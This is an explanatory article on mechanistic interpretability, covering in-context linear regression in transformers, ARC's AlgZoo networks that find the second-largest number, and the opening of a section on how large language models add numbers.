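The transformer receives a list of pairs $(x,y)$ and a new $x$, and has to predict the matching $y$. All the pairs in a list follow one linear rule, $y=w\cdot x$, but the rule changes from list to list, so the network can't store it in its weights. It has to work out the rule from the list in a single run, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning, a term they also use when a language model picks up a task from a few examples in a prompt. In the version of the task in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), every $x$ and every $w$ is a list of 20 random numbers, and $y$ contains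 no noise.

The best prediction has a closed form. Write the $x$'s as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the $y$'s as a list $y$. The estimated weights are

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the prediction for a new $x$ is $\hat w\cdot x$. With $\lambda=0$ this is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors on the examples. With $\lambda>0$ it is ridge regression, which also penalises large weights.

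Least squares is the right choice when there is no noise. If there are at least as many independent examples as weights, it recovers $w$ exactly. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly. For example, if the only pair is $x=(1,1)$ and $y=2$, any two weights that add up to 2 fit. Least squares then picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares, here $(1,1)$, which is also the best guess if the true weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Ridge regression is better when the $y$'s are noisy. As Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues explain in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), its expected squared error is lowest at $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ when the noise and the weights are normally distributed with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$.

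### One prediction, several ways to reach it

For the example pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $X^\top X=1^2+2^2=5$ and $X^\top y=1\times2+2\times4=10$. Least squares gives $\hat w=10/5=2$ directly, so it predicts $2\times3=6$ for the query 3.

Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error. For half the summed squared error, the slope at $w$ is $5w-10$. Starting from $w=0$ with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives $w=1$ and a prediction of 3. The second gives $w=1.5$ and a prediction of 4.5, and the third a prediction of 5.25. Each step halves the remaining error, so the prediction approaches 6 without reaching it. Newton's method also uses the rate at which the slope changes, called the curvature, which is 5 here. It sets the step by dividing the slope by the curvature, so it moves from $w=0$ to $w=10/5=2$ and predicts 6 after one step.

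That division becomes a matrix inversion when $x$ has several entries. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, therefore consider a different procedure, Iterative Newton, which approaches the inverse of $S=X^\top X$ by multiplying and subtracting:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k.$$

In the example, $M$ should approach $1/5$. Starting from 0.1, the procedure runs as follows.

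| Newton updates | Estimate of 1/5 | Prediction | Gradient steps needed for the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 5.625 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 5.977 | 8 |

Ten updates of Iterative Newton would match 1,024 steps of gradient descent. With this starting value, the two methods differ only in speed. Gradient descent also reaches every prediction that Iterative Newton makes, so one prediction isn't enough to tell which method produced it.

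Papers on this task make three different claims, which are easy to confuse:

- A transformer can implement a method, meaning that suitable weights exist.
- A trained transformer's outputs match those of the method.
- A trained transformer carries out the steps of the method.

Only the last of these concerns the learned algorithm.

### Weights that implement a known method

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which one attention layer performs one gradient step. They use linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns scores into proportions and multiplies each value directly by its score. Each position holds one pair, and the last position holds the query with a zero in place of $y$. Keys and queries read only $x$, values are $-y$, and a final factor acts as the step size. For the query 3, the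 layer computes:

| Pair | Score | Value | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products add up to −30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives −3. The output layer flips the sign, which gives 3, the same result as one gradient step.

The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the prediction of the rule $w=1$ from each $y$, which leaves the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer with the same weights then adds $0.1\times(3\times1+6\times2)=1.5$, for a total of 4.5, the result of two gradient steps. Each further layer adds another step by changing the data, without computing $w$ explicitly.

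Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers with ordinary attention and MLPs can also implement gradient descent, or compute the closed-form solution one example at a time, using the Sherman–Morrison formula to update an inverse matrix after each one. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform $k$ updates of Iterative Newton in $k+8$ layers, with three layers to set up the first estimate, one for each update and five to read out the prediction.

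The proofs show that a transformer can implement any of these methods, but they give no reason to expect one over the others. Each implementation also needs particular weights. For example, the linear transformer in *Context Collapse* (2026) performs preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the steps in different directions, if its weight matrices satisfy a sparsity constraint. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that it isn't obvious that training finds such weights. The same was true of Gromov's handwritten weights for modular addition until he compared them with trained ones.

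### Which predictor the outputs match

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on lists of 40 pairs, mostly with eight numbers in each $x$, and compared their predictions with those of standard methods. Without noise, a 16-layer network's predictions were very close to those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples, even fewer than eight, where many rules fit the data. With noise, the predictions were closest to those of ridge regression, and for every noise level they tried, the $\lambda$ that gave the closest match was the optimal one.

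The best-matching algorithm also changed with depth. On data without noise, the outputs of one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. The match with ridge regression doesn't show that the shallower networks compute its closed form, since in the worked example, three steps of gradient descent and ridge regression with $\lambda\approx0.71$ both predict 5.25.

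Some of these networks were also too narrow for the closed-form construction of Akyürek and colleagues, which needs a width that grows with the square of the number of entries in $x$. When $x$ had eight entries, a width of 16 was enough to produce outputs close to those of ridge regression. If these networks compute a closed form, they must use a method that needs less width.

To see how the prediction develops from layer to layer, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention on the 20-number task, then froze it and trained a new output layer on the internal values at each depth. They compared each layer's predictions with those of Iterative Newton and gradient descent after different numbers of steps. Between layers 3 and 9, each further layer corresponded to about three more updates of Iterative Newton. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the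 transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps.

They then made the problem harder for gradient descent by using inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in some directions than in others. A step size small enough for the steep directions makes very slow progress in the flat ones. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched the result of 21 Iterative Newton updates. The steep directions differed from list to list, so the network couldn't have corrected for them with one fixed rescaling.

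Fu and colleagues conclude only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature. They don't claim that it runs Iterative Newton specifically, because BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also kept pace with the layers. The trained network can't be following their own construction, which fits only four updates into 12 layers, because the network's output matched the result of 21 updates.

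The match also depends on the architecture. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network older than the transformer, learned the same task less accurately, and its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer. Its errors were more similar to those of online gradient descent, which adjusts the rule after each example, than to those of Iterative Newton. The similarity scores were 0.954 and 0.920, where 1 means that the errors are proportional. The transformer scored 0.806 against online gradient descent and 0.991 against Iterative Newton.

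The layer-by-layer comparison is better evidence than final outputs because it also tests how quickly the predictions improve. But it still compares only predictions, which Fu and colleagues read out using layers trained for the purpose. They didn't alter the network's internal values to see whether the later predictions changed as Newton's method would require. The speed of improvement is also imperfect evidence of the method, because Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and progresses as fast as a second-order method.

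### Looking for the steps inside

The clearest evidence about the steps comes from the smallest network, a single layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues trained it on lists of ten examples and compared its weights with their handwritten ones. After a simple rescaling that doesn't affect the output, the two sets looked the same, and a network with the average of the two had the same loss as either. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer's errors grew just as gradient descent's did.

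This is strong evidence that the trained layer performs a gradient step. But *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single gradient step is the best possible method for one layer of linear attention. The result for one layer therefore doesn't tell us much about deeper networks, which can implement more methods.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with two and five layers, which did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent but matched a variant called GD++. This variant also changes the inputs at each step, replacing $x_j$ with $x_j-\gamma\sum_i x_i(x_i\cdot x_j)$. With a suitable $\gamma$, this evens out the steep and flat directions of the loss, which allows faster progress. Averaging the trained and handwritten weights still worked for a network that applied the same layer twice, but it raised the loss for five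 separate layers. The evidence that the five-layer network implements GD++ is therefore mainly that their outputs match.

The dispute between gradient descent and second-order methods is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Von Oswald and colleagues describe GD++ as a correction for curvature and note that it resembles a rough approximation of an inverse matrix. Both groups found that deeper transformers progress faster than plain gradient descent.

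Akyürek and colleagues used probes to search a 16-layer network for intermediate results. The probes could recover $X^\top y$ by about layer 7 and the least-squares weights by about layer 12. Gradient descent, Newton's method and the closed form all use $X^\top y$ (the 10 in the worked example) and all lead to the same weights, so finding these quantities doesn't show which method the network uses. Non-linear probes did better than linear ones, which suggests that the trained network stores these quantities differently from the handwritten constructions. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and didn't test whether the network uses what the probes found.

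A more specific test appears in Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*. Each $x$ is a single number, and the line need not pass through zero. For a query $u$, least squares then predicts

$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}(u-\bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, $V$ is the variance of the $x$'s and $C$ measures how $x$ and $y$ vary together. For the two pairs in the worked example, this is $3+\frac{0.5}{0.25}(3-1.5)=6$.

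Linear attention can multiply and add, but it can't divide $C$ by $V$. Hagiwara's handwritten network divides using layer normalization, a standard part of transformers that subtracts the average of the numbers at a position and divides by their standard deviation. In the second of its two layers, the network normalizes four numbers at each position: $V$, a tiny multiple of $C$ times the input's distance from $\bar x$, the negative of that number, and $-V$. Their standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so normalization divides the tiny number by $V$, apart from a fixed factor.

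If a trained network uses this trick, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should rise and fall with $1/V$. Hagiwara trained ten networks of the same design and measured the correlation between the two. It was above 0.9 in only two of them. Four of the ten illustrate how little the outputs reveal:

| Training run | Average squared error | Correlation with $1/V$ |
|---|---|---|
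| 1 | 0.00072 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.00063 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.00074 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.00105 | 0.93 |

Runs 1 and 8 are about equally accurate, but only run 1 shows clear signs of dividing in this way. The most accurate network, from run 4, doesn't fit the construction well either. Networks with nearly the same outputs seem to use different mechanisms here, whereas with XOR, several explanations passed the tests for a single network.

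In run 1, Hagiwara found that one number at the query's position had a correlation of −0.994 with the least-squares prediction, and an output that used only this number gave almost the same line. The other numbers corrected most of the remaining difference from least squares, but Hagiwara could not explain how. The training favoured the closed form, because the target was the least-squares prediction instead of a noisy $y$, and a penalty pushed unneeded input and output weights towards zero. Even so, eight of the ten networks showed no strong sign of the proposed division.

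The original construction is also inaccurate for short lists, because it includes the query's $x$ in the sum for $\bar x$ but still divides by the number of pairs. In the worked example, $\bar x$ would become $(1+2+3)/2=3$ instead of 1.5. A follow-up paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), excludes the query with a mask, so the construction works for lists of any length. It also reports a trained network that uses the corrected mechanism, ignoring differences in weights that don't change the output.

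### Ordinary attention and language models

One objection to the evidence for gradient descent is that it comes from simplified transformers. Ordinary attention uses softmax, which turns scores into positive proportions, whereas a gradient step needs the scores themselves, including negative ones. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match one gradient step, but two heads came much closer. For a small score $z$, $e^z$ is about $1+z$, so a second head can subtract the unwanted 1. The trained weights showed this kind of cancellation. Adding layer normalization also made the match worse.

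They also tried giving the network $x$ and $y$ at separate positions, as most other studies do. With this input, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer seemed to copy each $y$ to the position of its $x$, and the network learned this copying only with softmax. This may be one reason the one-layer networks of Akyürek and colleagues, which also received $x$ and $y$ separately, matched a gradient step so poorly.

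These experiments only partly answer the objection. Trained weights closely match handwritten ones for linear attention, but the evidence for ordinary deep transformers comes mostly from comparing outputs. In continuing research on less simplified tasks, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by kernel gradient descent, which uses a measure of similarity between inputs.

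These findings may not extend to language models. The networks in these experiments were trained only on lists of regression examples, so training rewarded them directly for learning from a list, whereas language models are trained on text. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, though they expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. According to Fu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues concluded from experiments on language tasks that language models given examples behave much like models fine-tuned on them by gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that real language models do not learn this way. Even if Dai and colleagues are right about the behaviour, it would not establish that language models use gradient descent, because different methods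 can produce the same outputs, as the worked example shows.

Von Oswald and colleagues partly answer the related objection that language involves more than linear relationships. An MLP can first turn the inputs into non-linear features, and attention can then perform a gradient step on a linear model of those features. They trained such a network to predict points on sine waves, and its predictions closely matched those of an MLP whose output layer they had adjusted by one gradient step. This extends the method to curves but doesn't show that language models use it.

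*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the learned method depends on the training data, so results from regression may also transfer poorly. The experiments with noise show this dependence on a small scale, since the $\lambda$ that best described the network's predictions changed with the noise in its training lists.

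## The second-largest number, an easy task without a known formula for the network

Researchers dispute the steps that transformers with up to 16 layers use for regression, but much smaller networks can also be hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on formal explanations of neural networks, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The collection has four families of networks, each of which performs one simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It considers one with 32 parameters more or less fully understood, but has not yet managed to explain another with 432.

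The task fits in a program of two lines:

```
i = position of the largest number in the list
answer = position of the largest number, ignoring position i
```

For the list 4, 9, 7, the first line finds the 9 and the second finds the 7. A recurrent network can't follow this program literally, because the program goes through the list twice and the network reads it only once. A one-pass program would keep the two largest numbers so far, along with their positions, and update them after each new number.

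The networks have $d$ hidden neurons and read a list of $n$ numbers, $x_0$ to $x_{n-1}$:

$$h_0=0,\qquad h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t),\qquad \text{logits}=W^{oh}h_n.$$

The vector $h$ holds the values of the hidden neurons. $W^{hi}$ feeds in the new number, $W^{hh}$ carries over the previous values, and $W^{oh}$ turns the final values into one logit per position. Together, the three matrices have $d+d^2+nd$ parameters. ARC measures accuracy on lists of numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

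### Two neurons and two numbers

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC gives weights for a two-neuron network that always finds it. If the neurons hold $u$ and $v$, reading a number $x$ changes them to

$$u\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(-u+v+x),\qquad v\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v-x),$$

and the final logits are $u-v$ for the first position and $v-u$ for the second.

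| List | $(u,v)$ after the first number | Second step before ReLU | $(u,v)$ at the end | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | (3, 0) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | −2, 2 | Second position |
| 1, 3 | (1, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | 2, −2 | First position |

The same calculation works for any two numbers. After the first step, $v-u=-x_0$, whether $x_0$ is positive or negative. The logits are therefore $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$, and the smaller number always gets the higher logit. This network has a closed form with a three-line proof.

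The trained version has 10 parameters and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. To explain it, ARC first rescaled the neurons. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the output, so ARC could set the input weights to $+1$ and $-1$, as in the hand-built network. All the other weights then had the same signs as the hand-built ones but different sizes.

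Suppose $x_0$ is positive. Before the second ReLU, the first neuron's value is $x_1-px_0$ and the second's is $rx_0-x_1$, where $p$ is between 0 and 1 and $r$ is at least 1. (In the hand-built network, $p$ and $r$ are both 1.) Let $D$ be the second position's logit minus the first's, which should be positive when $x_0>x_1$, and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the positive factors from the output weights.

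| Where $x_1$ lies | Neurons on | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $px_0$ | Second | $k_2(rx_0-x_1)$ |
| Between $px_0$ and $rx_0$ | Both | $(k_1p+k_2r)\,x_0-(k_1+k_2)\,x_1$ |
| Above $rx_0$ | First | $k_1(px_0-x_1)$ |

When only one neuron is on, $D$ has the right sign for any weights in these ranges. The middle region is the difficult one because it contains the line $x_0=x_1$, where the answer changes. $D$ changes sign on that line only if the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ are equal. In the trained network they agree to about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. Negative values of $x_0$ give three more regions of the same kind, for six in all.

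The network changes its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, and it is wrong in the two thin wedges between that line and $x_0=x_1$. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 radians, so together they cover about 1/2,048 radians. Every direction in the plane is equally likely for these inputs, so the error rate is $1/(2\pi\times2{,}048)$, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC's measured rate was very close to this.

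### Estimates without samples

ARC calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate, because it comes from reasoning about the weights. Sampling instead infers the accuracy from individual runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that takes $n$ bits as input. Suppose a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would still assume an average of 0 on the other inputs and return $100/2^n$, because the analysis has found no structure that links them to the hundred tested.

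Because of this caution, a mechanistic estimator needs an explanation of the structure to do well. ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a suitable explanation always exists. The precise claim is that for any network, some mechanistic method has a mean squared error no higher than that of sampling for the same amount of computation, provided the method is given an explanation, or "advice", no longer than roughly the network's weights. The advice could simply contain the answer to a single question, so ARC requires the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

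For the 10-parameter network, the estimate took a few operations. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate, because the network makes a mistake on only about one list in 13,000.

ARC has a second, stricter test called surprise accounting, which measures how much about a network still looks like coincidence after someone has explained it. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces it with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an "or" adds one bit, since it could have been an "and". An "or" of two random bits is true three quarters of the time, which reduces the remaining surprise to $256\log_2(4/3)\approx106$ bits, for a total of about 107.

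The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of the two halves is always true. Checking this takes 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates, and afterwards the outputs are no surprise at all. The total is 23 bits. In general,

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise that remains given it}.$$

For the 10-parameter network, almost nothing remains to be explained after the analysis, so the total is what the checks cost.

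| Check on the weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in $W^{hh}$ is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the 2 middle regions, 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

(The comparisons in the third row already follow from the checks above them, as the formulas for $D$ show, so 36 bits would be enough.) ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Nobody can measure that number exactly, but training probably did have to tune the two middle regions to this precision, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood.

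### Why ARC asks for a figure

ARC thinks researchers have neglected complete explanations partly because they don't agree on what one is. It proposes that, for a network trained to minimise some loss, an explanation amounts to a mechanistic estimate of that loss. These examples use accuracy instead because the two are closely related. This definition lets researchers compare explanations. For example, "The network guesses one of ten positions, so its accuracy is 10%" is a mechanistic estimate, but a very bad one. The definition also prevents an investigator from describing only the tidy neurons, since every neuron that affects the answers affects the accuracy.

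Unlike a compact proof, such an estimate may assume that the unexplained parts have no hidden structure. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. The conclusion may need revising if someone finds more structure.

ARC also has the practical reason that some failures may be too rare for sampling to find. If a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, it occurs once in $10^{18}$ inputs, and a sampler would need about that many runs to see it. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

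A method can estimate a network's accuracy correctly by chance, so ARC tests it on many noisy copies of the network, made by adding random numbers to the weights, and averages the squared error over the copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds would be better but would take more compute.

### Four neurons and three numbers

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes lists of three numbers and is right on 98.5% of them. It already has too many linear regions for ARC to accept a region-by-region check as an explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation cover several regions. ARC made two estimates of the network's accuracy this way, using different numbers of symmetries. Both did about as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. By surprise accounting, ARC thinks it has more or less a full understanding,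 but is less sure than for the smaller network. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that is right on 99.99% of lists, so the trained weights were some way from the best available.

### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

The network that ARC could not fully explain has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and reaches 95.3% accuracy. Each list produces 160 on-or-off states, one for each neuron at each step, and there are too many possible patterns to check one by one. ARC instead looked for neurons whose function it could recognise.

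After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to receive almost nothing from the other 14. If we ignore the small weights, reading a number $x$ changes them to

$$n_2\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4),\qquad n_4\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-(n_2+n_4)\big).$$

If $m$ is the sum of the two neurons, the new sum is $m+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-m)$, because neither is ever negative. This equals $\max(x,m)$ by the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b$. The sum is therefore always the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive. This is the same kind of invariant as the one for a loop that adds up whole numbers. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the latest increase.

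Three more neurons build on these two:

$$n_7\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4-x),\quad n_6\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-x),\quad n_1\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4+n_6-n_7-x).$$

By the same identity, neuron 7 becomes the maximum of all numbers so far, minus the current one. Neuron 6 uses only $n_2$, which doesn't yet include the previous number, so it becomes the maximum with the previous number left out, again minus the current one. For neuron 1, $n_7$ was the old maximum minus the previous number, so $n_2+n_4-n_7$ is the previous number. Adding it to $n_6$ gives back the maximum that $n_6$ had stored, which leaves out the number two places before the current one.

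For the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the five neurons run as follows.

| Number read | $n_2$ | $n_4$ | $n_7$ | $n_6$ | $n_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the last number, 4, to the final row gives 5 for neuron 7, 5 for neuron 6 and 4 for neuron 1. The maximum stays at 5 without the 3 but drops to 4 without the 5. The number whose removal lowers the maximum is the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest.

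ARC extended the pattern into a hand-built network with 22 neurons, which computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and uses them to reach 99% accuracy. A network also needs some other way to locate the second-largest number, because the lists 5, 3, 1, 0 and 5, 1, 3, 0 have the same maxima even though the 3 is in a different position. The maxima are also wrong when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, because they never fall below 0. This happens in 11 out of 1,024 lists, which may account for much of the network's 1% error.

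### The other eleven neurons

ARC's account covers five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other eleven have strong connections to many neurons, so no small group can be studied separately. The hand-built network doesn't help much because it has six more neurons than the trained one, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.

The formulas for the five neurons also ignore small weights. These weights matter little for neurons 2 and 4, but neuron 1 depends on four other neurons whose formulas are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC has not worked out how large the errors are or how often they change an answer.

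As a result, nobody can derive the network's 95.3% accuracy from these formulas. If all 16 neurons followed such formulas exactly, the network might almost always be right, and the interesting quantity is its error rate. Running the network on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications and typically gives the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC has issued a public challenge to match this. It would regard success as a major research breakthrough, and it expects that a solution would have to combine formulas for neurons with the symmetry method, mostly using an algorithm rather than working by hand.

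### What readers found

Two readers took up the challenge in forum comments, which nobody has reviewed. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The signal that each receives from the previous hidden values closely fits

$$a(\delta)\,M+b(\delta)\,\max(S,0),$$

where $M$ is the largest number so far, $S$ is the second-largest so far, and $\delta$ is how long ago the largest one came. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between neurons. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, though closer to 0.95 for some subsets of the data.

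ARC's formulas are special cases of this one. For example, neuron 6 receives $n_2$, which equals $\max(S,0)$ if the latest number is the largest and $M$ otherwise. Neuron 8 is the new element, but its formula is a surrogate, since the reader fitted the coefficients to the network's values and could only partly explain how the weights produce them. The reader hadn't examined ten of the other neurons and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. ARC replied that the analysis was a good start.

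The other reader, Keane, found that ablating almost any neuron severely damages the network, so the eleven unexplained neurons aren't redundant. When he set all but the two largest numbers in each list to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its errors come from interference by the eight smaller numbers.

ARC asked Keane whether he could turn his observations into a mechanistic estimate, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He then worked out which neurons are on at each step for these simplified lists. This let him combine the remaining steps into a single matrix for each pair of positions that the two numbers can occupy, for a total of 90. The matrices have much in common. When the largest number comes first, three directions explain 94% to 98% of the variance in the logits, and when it comes second, one direction explains 87%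 to 93%.

This is the most detailed description of the whole network so far, and it covers how the network finds the position. It can't yet predict the network's accuracy, because it describes the network on simplified lists, where the network makes no errors. No one appears to have found a complete solution since.

### Estimates for random networks

ARC has since made progress on estimation, though for networks with random weights. The simplest case is one ReLU neuron with weights 3 and 4 and two independent standard normal inputs. Its weighted sum is normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so we can calculate the neuron's average output without running it, as $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. In later layers the sums are only roughly normal, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that corrects for this by carrying statistics called cumulants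 from layer to layer. Cumulants include the mean, the variance and relations between several neurons at once.

For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, this reaches the accuracy of sampling with about $1/n$ of the computation. ARC tested it on MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations. They often took longer to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to adapt them to the hardware. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods competitive with sampling for some other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

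None of this solves the 432-parameter network, which differs from these MLPs in two ways that ARC expects to make the problem harder. Training can create relations among many neurons that a random network wouldn't have, and the method would need advice about which relations to track. ARC also thinks that reusing the same weights at every step makes even random recurrent networks much harder than random MLPs, because interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance.

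### Whether tiny networks are worth explaining

ARC published the collection during an argument about what interpretability research should aim for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved in 2025 from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which have a checkable result and stand in for a safety goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or probing its internal values, and developing new ones only when those fail. The team thinks research driven by curiosity can be very effective but can also get "caught in rabbit holes", so it needs a time limit and a proxy task at the end.

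The team's leader is Neel Nanda, whose analysis of modular addition is among the most complete explanations of any trained network. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the change with an example from Anthropic, where researchers studied whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. Adding a vector to the model's internal values worked better there than more complex methods. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". In the interview, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he describes as simple, boring and effective.

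ARC, by contrast, argues that the ambitious side of the field has put too little work into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partial accounts of enormous ones. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC considers a full understanding of its small networks practically a prerequisite for a full understanding of language models. This is an argument about difficulty, since a language model may use a different method from a recurrent network with 16 neurons. Someone who shares Nanda's doubts could take the 432-parameter network as evidence that full understanding is out of reach. ARC allows for that reading and hopes the collection will either help researchers succeed or show them how hard the problem is.

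Nanda and ARC also mean different things by "understanding". Nanda doubts that people will ever understand large models deeply and reliably, and ARC doesn't expect them to either. ARC imagines an explanation in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as unreadable, which an algorithm would use to estimate the network's behaviour. It so describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Failing to find any efficient estimate would count against this programme, but failing to find readable formulas for the other eleven neurons would not.

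ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the programme depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists tend to assume about their own subjects. He thinks this is very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation. He thinks this is less likely than not. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

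## Addition in large language models

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 from right to left. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. This loop over the digits works for numbers of any length, so it is the obvious algorithm for a language model to learn.

Column addition, which starts with the last digits and carries to the left, suits people with pencil and paper better than it suits a language model. A model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that it treats as single symbols. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so when it adds 36 and 59, it receives 36 as one symbol instead of a 3 and a 6. Unless it writes out intermediate steps, it also has to produce 95 all at once. Models that write digits separately have to write the 9 before the 5, even though the 9 depends on the carry from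 the last digits. Researchers have proposed four accounts of what models trained on general text do instead.

### Neurons that vote for answers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its value from a different prompt. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. On a scale from 0 (every part replaced with its average) to 1 (the full model), Llama 3 8B scored 0.96 with only these parts left intact.

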